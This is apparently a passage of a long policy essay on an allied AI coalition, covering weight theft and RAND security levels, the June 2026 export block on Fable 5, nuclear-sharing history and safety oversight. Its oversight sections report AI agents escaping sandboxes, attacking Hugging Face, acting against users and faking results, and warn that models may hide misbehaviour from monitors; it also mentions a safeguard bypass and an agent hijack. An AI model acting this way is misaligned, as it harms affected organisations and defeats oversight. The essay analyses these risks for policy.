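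Nobody can take back a research method once other researchers know it. Suppose again that each year compute grows five-fold and better methods triple what each chip can do. A rival that stole a year's worth of unpublished methods would save about five months (ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years).

Whether stolen methods or stolen weights are more dangerous depends on who takes them. A terrorist group could not afford to train a frontier model, so the methods would be nearly useless to it, but it might be able to run a stolen model. China has enough chips to train its own models. Stolen weights would let it catch up immediately but would soon be out of date, while stolen methods would help it train every later model.

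Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. Sharing weights with one ally is much safer, but the original owner can't supervise an ally's data centre as closely as its own. Secrecy also delays the spread of AI capabilities for only a limited time, perhaps half a year for hacking ability, judging by the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones.

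### RAND's five security levels

The most detailed public study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking the developer's network, bribing its staff and tampering with its hardware. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
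|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal employee | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

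Keeping weights from a terrorist group might require level 3, but China is a stronger attacker and requires level 4, or level 5 if its government decides that a particular model is worth almost any effort. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach level 5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from intelligence agencies.

Much of the advice on protecting model weights is to keep fewer copies and let fewer people near them. A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the building. If the weights fill two terabytes and the site lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy them, which gives the guards time to notice. Sharing weights with allies works against these measures, because the developer has to send out a complete copy and more people have to handle it.

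There is little public evidence of how secure developers are in 2026. No company is publicly known to have reached level 4. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its weights. It said they should stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but did not claim they would stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. This claim corresponds roughly to level 3. In November 2026, the company delayed its next model partly to improve the security of its weights.

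### Counting the copies

If each site holding the weights has a 5 per cent chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft from *n* sites that year is 1 − 0.95^*n*. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but it illustrates how fast the risk grows as more sites hold the weights.

| Sites holding the weights | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
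| One site, at 5% | 5% |
| Five independent sites, at 5% each | 23% |
| Ten independent sites, at 5% each | 40% |
| Nine independent sites at 1% and one at 20% | 27% |
| Ten sites at 5% each, mostly through a flaw they all share | 21% |

With five sites, the chance of a theft within three years is 54 per cent.

Real sites differ in how secure they are, and the weakest one matters most. In the fourth row, halving the risk at all nine good sites would lower the total risk only from 27 to 24 per cent, while bringing the weak site up to the standard of the others would lower it to 10 per cent. A coalition should therefore set a minimum standard for any site that holds weights, and refuse to send copies to any ally, even a close one, that can't meet it.

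The last row assumes a 3 per cent yearly chance that thieves exploit a flaw common to all ten sites, such as a fault in shared security software, with the rest of each site's risk independent. The sites then tend to fail together, so years in which only one fails are rarer. This does not justify using the same software everywhere. If the shared flaw added to the 5 per cent risk that each site already had, the total risk would rise from 40 to 42 per cent, and several thieves could exploit the flaw at once.

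Thieves also choose their targets, so the coalition's risk of theft may be close to that of its least secure member. A spy agency that can attack only one site a year will pick the one that looks easiest. Against such an opponent, adding a badly guarded second site could be disastrous, even though a well-guarded tenth would add little risk.

A foreign data centre that runs a frontier model needs a copy of the weights, and if it also trains the model, its staff may learn how the developer trained it. This is already a practical concern. Anthropic is considering Australia, among other countries, as a second location for training its models, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) notes that the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt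 AI campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

Both countries signed November's San Francisco Declaration. Its definition of sensitive technology covers knowledge as well as goods, software and materials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories could next agree on how well to protect that technology, for instance by requiring RAND's security level 4 wherever a member stores frontier weights.

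### How Britain and America shared the atomic bomb

British scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible and gave the Americans their report. The American project soon overtook the British one, and by early 1943 its managers were telling the British very little. Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation that August in the Quebec Agreement. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving anyone else information about it. The agreement also set up a joint committee in Washington to oversee the work.

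The consent clause worked once, in July 1945, when the British representative on the committee formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. By then Britain had little practical power to refuse, because the bombs, factories and aircraft were American.

Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project throughout. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, also passed on secrets. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 closely copied the American design, and historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. Working with Britain let in one of the most damaging spies, but Hall would still have had access to a purely American project.

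In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain. Churchill and Roosevelt had kept the Quebec Agreement secret, so McMahon and most of his colleagues did not know what America had promised. The recent discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which included a British physicist, had also made sharing unpopular. Two years later Britain gave up its right of consent in return for limited cooperation.

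The cut-off did not protect the design Fuchs had already given away, or stop Britain from testing its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Congress allowed the president to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. In practice that meant Britain, and the resulting agreement is still in force.

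An AI coalition should therefore put its sharing rules into law, so that later legislatures at least know when they are breaking them. An ally cut off from frontier AI would find it harder to recover than Britain did. Britain needed six years and at most a few hundred kilograms of nuclear material to make its first bombs, whereas the ally would need vast numbers of chips, which it would probably have to buy from American companies.

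### The block of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order stated that it created no compulsory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for cyberdefence.

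Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

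The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes extending export controls to AI models, and to access to them, as unprecedented.

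The weights had not gone abroad. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that models like these usually stay on servers in the United States, and only access to them crosses borders. American law also recognises "deemed exports", in which a foreigner in the United States receives controlled knowledge. If using a model counts as receiving such knowledge, then giving a Canadian engineer in California access to it would be an export. Reddie considers it debatable whether existing law supports this.

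Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given no written details of its concern, and that the UK AI Security Institute was among those that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The shutdown therefore cut off British officials who had helped make the model safer.

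#### Was the danger real?

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had found nothing special. It later reported that all the other models it tested, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in the result of those tests, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat, so outsiders can't settle the question.

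#### Britain asks for an exemption

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked Washington to restore access for British citizens and companies. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that he was told there was "zero chance". An American official called exempting even a G7 ally "completely illogical", according to the New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). Both remarks came from anonymous sources.

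The official had a point if the flaw was serious, because a criminal could exploit it through a British account as easily as through any other. But a criminal could also have used an American account, and the order did not restrict Americans. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected to lift the controls for the whole world rather than country by country, so Britain would not be freed from them sooner despite its decades of sharing intelligence and nuclear secrets with America.

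#### The "trusted partners" scheme

The "trusted partners" that G7 leaders discussed at Évian a few days later might be countries or companies, and would use American models to strengthen their cyberdefences, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that Europe's access was also in America's interest because their financial systems are connected. For example, if a bank in Frankfurt can't find its security flaws, the resulting losses may spread to New York.

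European and American officials also discussed such a scheme, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reports that Washington made no commitment.

The phrase soon took on a different meaning. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. These were American companies and government agencies on a list attached to his letter. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so a British engineer at a listed company could use the model even though the British government could not. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5, which remained blocked.

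#### Lifting the controls

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose the controls.

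Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. It made no such promise to allied governments, and said only that it was working with Washington to extend Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners.

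During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. This could make another block easier. In June the order also cut off American customers, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. If Anthropic can identify foreigners next time, a new order could block allies without cutting off Americans.

### What allies may use and test now

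Allies have had general access to Fable 5 since July. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations later that month, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Australia's security agencies were among those initially barred from Mythos, but HeadTopics reported in November that Washington had partly relaxed that restriction. No scheme has been published for the G7's idea of giving trusted countries a recognised status.

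For newer models, the rules are mostly secret. Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the voluntary framework covers. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare, listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies cannot plan around the rules without seeing them, and an American company may refuse an ally's lawful request to be safe.

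Conner regards the framework as compulsory in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, he points out that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request and released it widely only after officials approved in July. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes even American firms struggling to find out how to qualify as trusted partners.

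Britain's access to American models proved uncertain in late September, when the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop giving the UK AI Security Institute their new models before release. It argued that America should test American companies' models first. Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of British and American reports, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

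The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testers can again see models early only because of that reversal.

Biden's AI Diffusion Framework regulated where companies could store the weights of advanced models but placed almost no restrictions on close allies, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained. The government had stopped foreigners from using a model on American servers, but according to Reddie, in June 2026 the Commerce Department was not enforcing its licence requirement for exporting weights.

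Several proposals would make access more predictable. The Atlantic Council article calls for public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of serious harm, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days unless the government presents new evidence. Allies would then at least know why a model was blocked and when the block was due to end. Rasser proposes an American agency to review the security of AI models, with a path towards allies recognising each other's reviews. If Britain and America accepted each other's tests, each could rely on the other's results for many models and ask for deep access only where it had doubts.

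Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who helps lead efforts to regulate AI, would prioritize Australia and the other Five Eyes countries. Their intelligence services have long vetted people who handle shared secrets. But the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose chokepoints the coalition needs most, are all outside Five Eyes. The United States could immediately guarantee them use of its models and share the results of safety tests. It could then add deep access as their testers and security services met a common standard, all without making another copy of the weights.

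## Overseeing safety inside the coalition

Sharing safety test results with allies helps little unless the tests find real dangers and somebody acts on the findings. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, doubts that a coalition in a hurry can do this. His objection would apply even if the chip controls worked perfectly and no ally left.

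### A race that nobody wins

In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that if democracies try to build AGI first, China will almost certainly try too, and both will cut corners on safety to save time. He calls this a suicide race because the winner would get an AI it could not control and both sides would lose, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

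The argument depends on Tegmark's prediction that companies will build AGI before anyone learns to control it. He pointed out that most alignment work in 2024 trained models not to say harmful things, which may only teach them to hide harmful aims. He also expected AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and thought that research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged companies to publish a plan, and argued that any company claiming to have a secret one is lying, because if it lost the race it would want the winner's AI to be under control. But a method for controlling a model can also make it more useful to customers, so a company that expects to win has a reason to keep the method to itself.

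Tegmark would let companies build as much "tool AI" as they like, meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, provided it meets binding national safety standards. AGI would have to wait, like a drug without approval, until its developers could quantify the risk. By his figures, jet engines fail less than once in a million hours, and a nuclear reactor has a yearly meltdown risk below one in a million. Nobody can calculate such a number for AGI, so for now his standard would effectively ban its development. He thinks America and China would each adopt the standard, since neither government wants to lose power to a machine, and would then press other countries to follow.

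### What defenders of the coalition can reply

A lead could give the coalition more time to work on alignment, but an extra year or two would not help much if Barnett and Scher are right that the work could take decades.

Another reply is that China may refuse to hold back. A simple example shows why this matters even if both governments fear AGI. Suppose a government values being the only one with a controllable AGI at 100, a world without AGI at 60, a rival's controllable AGI at 0, and loss of control at −100. It thinks building AGI has a probability *p* of ending in loss of control.

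If the rival holds back, going ahead is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*. This is less than the 60 from holding back if *p* is above 20 per cent, so a government that thinks the risk is that high will hold back too. If the rival goes ahead, staying out is worth −100*p*, because the disaster would affect everyone. Joining the race, with an even chance of winning and no extra risk, is worth 50 − 150*p*, which is better for any *p* below 100 per cent. At a *p* of 30 per cent, the government would join unless it thought joining would raise the risk above 53 per cent.

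Two frightened governments may therefore race anyway if neither can see that the other has stopped. Tegmark's national standards would need a way for each side to check on the other.

The dispute also depends on how likely people think a lasting dictatorship is. One commenter on Tegmark's essay guessed that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody intervenes, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent. Whether or not Amodei holds these estimates, someone who did might reasonably accept a risk of losing control of AI that Tegmark would not.

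Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark on regulation. In June 2026 he proposed treating frontier models like aircraft. Qualified third parties would test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. The main difference is that Tegmark's standard would also apply before anyone develops a potentially uncontrollable system. The incidents of 2026 support Tegmark's approach, because some of the worst happened during developers' own tests, so a check at release would have come too late.

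### What oversight has to contain

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release. Oversight therefore has to start before training. At that stage, reviewers can examine how the previous model behaved, how the developer plans to contain the new one, and which results would stop training. They can then test unfinished versions during training and test the model again before the developer's staff start using it.

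Even that will miss some problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed failures that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, designed new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

The evaluators should not depend on the project for their appointment, pay or permission to publish. A coalition could pay them from a common fund and let its member governments choose them.

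A named body also needs the power to stop a training run. Suspicion should be enough to stop it, and the run should resume only after the members decide again under their voting rules. In the summer of 2026, members of the US Congress proposed a Kill Switch Act, which would allow federal authorities to halt AI models, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. A separate bipartisan bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Both bills would give powers to American officials, so allies that wanted a run stopped would still have to ask the US government.

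Members cannot ask for a stop if they do not know anything is wrong. Incident reports should therefore go to every member at once, including those without a frontier developer, because an escaped agent can attack computers anywhere. The reports should also cover failures that did no damage. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

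Employees may see a problem before evaluators do. They need a way to reach evaluators and member governments without going through their managers, and protection from dismissal if they use it. In a joint project, members would also have to protect such reports in their secrecy laws, or an engineer who told an allied government about a dangerous flaw might be prosecuted.

### Who noticed the trouble in 2026

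OpenAI's agents operated unchecked for four days when they attacked Hugging Face in July, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

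IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to such an incident. If those reports are right, the weakness was in how OpenAI handled the warning, and better tests alone would not have fixed it.

Both companies paused some of their work after the incidents. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a broader pause in September after another agent got around a restriction. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses show that a company in a close race can stop, at least briefly, but the companies decided what to stop and when to resume. In June, the US government blocked access to a finished model within hours, but it did so under export law, which gives it no clear power to stop a domestic training run.

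Outsiders learned most of the details afterwards. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They initially had two days and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so the investigators had to use other AI agents for much of the reading. Greenblatt said these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Investigators of a larger swarm would have the same problem unless they had much more time or much better tools.

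Public authorities also had to ask for information after the attack. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and the company's response (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has tested that figure, and it may rest on a different definition of an incident from METR's count of 44. With a common definition and a duty to report incidents, coalition members would not have to rely on lawsuits to learn how often agents escape control.

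### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. By early October, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

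Anthropic's eventual terms with METR were close to the pledge. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it conceals.

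On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Most of the agreements are for short, limited projects. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | It cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
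| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | It needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | It can use what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
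| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give outsiders much less access than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that nobody outside OpenAI has access to its internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that there are no agreed standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. thezvi welcomes the projects but observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows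 its own safety rules, which is the main thing a coalition would want to know.

Payment can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so a lack of money need not keep a nonprofit from doing this work. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose which evaluators to admit.

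### The White House accord and the network of institutes

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
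- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The second and fourth layers are useful because they make particular people inside each company responsible for fixing problems. But the accord creates no common auditor or testing method, and nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All six signatories are American companies, and none of the four layers gives allied governments a role. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments could later turn into law.

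The nearest thing to an oversight body for allies is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

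The network develops and shares testing methods. In July 2026 it published a guide to best practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has no power to inspect a company, obtain a model or stop a training run. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU. The American institute, CAISI, says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so other members cannot rely on CAISI to be impartial.

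National institutes can still find problems that companies miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. CAISI's testers first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI tested the product under a voluntary agreement. Such arrangements can easily lapse, as happened when British testers briefly lost early access to American models in the autumn of 2026.

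### Pressures particular to a coalition

Thousands of outsiders can look for flaws in a public model. In a secret joint project, only people cleared by its security officers could do so, and they would risk their careers by disagreeing in public. Security officers would also have legitimate reasons to keep evaluators out, since evaluators can be targets themselves. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. A coalition could train and clear evaluators in several countries before it needs them, and give their organisations the same protection as its own laboratories.

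Members may also rely too heavily on one another's tests. If three institutes test a model independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous behaviour, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent (0.3^3). If two accept the first one's report instead of running their own tests, the chance is still 30 per cent. If all three run tests using the same method, the chance is probably somewhere in between. The network's common methods make results easier to compare, but each institute should also run some tests of its own design and keep them secret from the others until testing is finished.

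Fear of a rival makes every pause harder to defend. An official who wants another month of testing would definitely lose a month of the lead, to guard against a disaster that may never happen. Commercial competition already has a similar effect. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the White House cut the period of government access in its June executive order to a month, from 90 days in an earlier draft. Members could reduce this pressure by agreeing before each run which test results will stop it, when they do not yet know how close China will be. Anyone who wanted to continue despite such a result would then have to argue for an exception.

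### Signs that oversight has failed

One sign of failing oversight is that victims, journalists or foreign governments keep discovering incidents before the developer does. Another is that employees stop talking to evaluators. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, evaluators will hear less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

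A low number of reported incidents could mean that the models are safe or that monitoring is poor. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour. In March, one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI later in the year had the same result.

A coalition can estimate how much misbehaviour its monitors miss by having evaluators secretly stage some. If the monitors catch 12 of 20 staged cases, or 60 per cent, then six real incidents reported over the same period would suggest that about ten occurred. The true number could be higher, since a capable model may hide its actions better than the evaluators hide theirs. If the detection rate fell as models became more capable, members would have a reason to halt the next run before anything went wrong.

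Members should also watch for changes and exceptions to the stopping rules. If developers loosen a limit just as a model approaches it, or if runs repeatedly get exceptions after test results that should stop them, the named body has lost its power, even if it still meets every month.

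## Winning consent at home

Evaluators can find out whether a model is under control, but only voters can give a mandate to decide what governments should do with it. The coalition strategy would bind voters to decisions that foreign officials help to make, largely in secret, about a technology that could change who governs them. Democracies have accepted similar arrangements for nuclear weapons, but advanced AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, might help a president win an election and read every citizen's messages.

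### From the voter to the laboratory

Political scientists often describe representative democracy as a chain of delegation. In a coalition with a joint project, voters would elect a parliament, parliament would supervise the government, the government would send a delegate to the coalition's council, and the council would instruct the project's laboratory. At each link, the people who delegate need to know what their agents are doing and be able to overrule or replace them.

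Dutch voters can hold their parliament to account, but parliament is less able to do the same to the government, because most of its members have no security clearance and cannot see the decisions they have to judge. At the council, Dutch voters may have no influence at all. Under Forethought's proposed voting rules, the United States alone could start a large training run, provided it followed the agreed safety policy. Dutch voters could replace their parliament and government, and the new minister could vote against the run, but it could still go ahead. Voters in every member country have only weak control over the laboratory, because its managers know more than the council does.

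American voters would have more influence over the council than voters in other member countries, since they choose the president who would dominate it. But Congress can also be unaware of what the executive has agreed to, as it was with the secret Quebec Agreement.

The chain is shorter if members only coordinate their policies, as O'Keefe and Amodei propose, because each parliament writes the common rules into its own law. Dutch voters would still have no say over the American laboratories that create most of the danger.

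### Treaties, executive agreements and declarations

Voters keep some control if their government can leave the coalition, so the legal form of the agreement matters. American law matters most because the other members depend on what the United States does.

| Route in the United States | Who has to approve | How long one example took | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | New START, 2010: eight months from signing to the Senate's approval | By giving notice, often six or twelve months |
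| Executive agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | The trade deal with Canada and Mexico: 14 months from signing to law | By giving notice, though lawyers dispute whether the president can do so alone |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Paris climate agreement: nine months from its adoption to America joining | By giving notice; Trump has left Paris twice |
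| Non-binding declaration | The president or an official | It can take effect the day it is signed | At once, as Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 |

For the United States, a treaty is much harder to join than to leave. President Clinton sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994, and the Senate has never approved it. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. Allies who want more assurance that the United States will stay in a treaty can ask Congress to restrict withdrawal by law, as it did for NATO in December 2023, when it forbade presidents to withdraw without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress.

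Most existing instruments are ones that governments could agree quickly, without a parliament's approval. The Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations are non-binding, and the American, Dutch and Japanese governments never published their 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment. Such agreements are reasonable for stating shared aims, but they would be a poor basis for sharing model weights or promising to stop a training run. A declaration leaves voters free to change course at the next election, but for the same reason it gives little assurance to an ally that has given up sales in China.

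### What the legislatures could do about AUKUS

Scrutiny of AUKUS, a partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, came after the decision to form it. The three governments negotiated it in secret and announced it on 15 September 2021. Australia's opposition leaders learned of it the day before and supported it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2024), America is to sell Australia three to five nuclear-powered submarines, and Australia will later build more to a joint design with Britain. A second part of the pact covers advanced technology, including AI.

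The Australian parliament's treaties committee examined the first information-sharing agreement within three months, in *Report 199* (2021). By then the government had approved $300 million for a task force to work out how to acquire the submarines. In July 2025, Australia and Britain signed the Geelong Treaty, which commits them to develop submarines together until the end of 2075. The Parliament of Australia's *Nuclear-Powered Submarine Partnership and Collaboration Agreement* records that officials consulted government departments but not the public, industry or campaign groups, because the treaty concerned national security.

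Australia's Treaties Committee held one public hearing on the Geelong Treaty and recommended ratification three months after receiving the text (*Treaties Committee recommends ratification of AUKUS-UK agreement and two defence treaties*, 2025). The committee could not amend the treaty, and the cabinet decides whether to ratify. Parliament had more power over spending and the laws needed to carry out the treaty, such as a customs exemption for British goods. A future Australian government can leave the treaty by consulting Britain and giving a year's written notice.

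British MPs began a full inquiry into AUKUS only in April 2025 and reported a year later, according to UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2025). Their defence committee thought the strategic case for the pact was sound and mainly criticised how ministers were carrying it out. UK Defence Journal's *Serious risks identified in new British submarine project* reports that the committee called the failure to publish an official review of AUKUS "deeply disappointing". The committee also warned that few people understood the programme, which would need public support across several elections.

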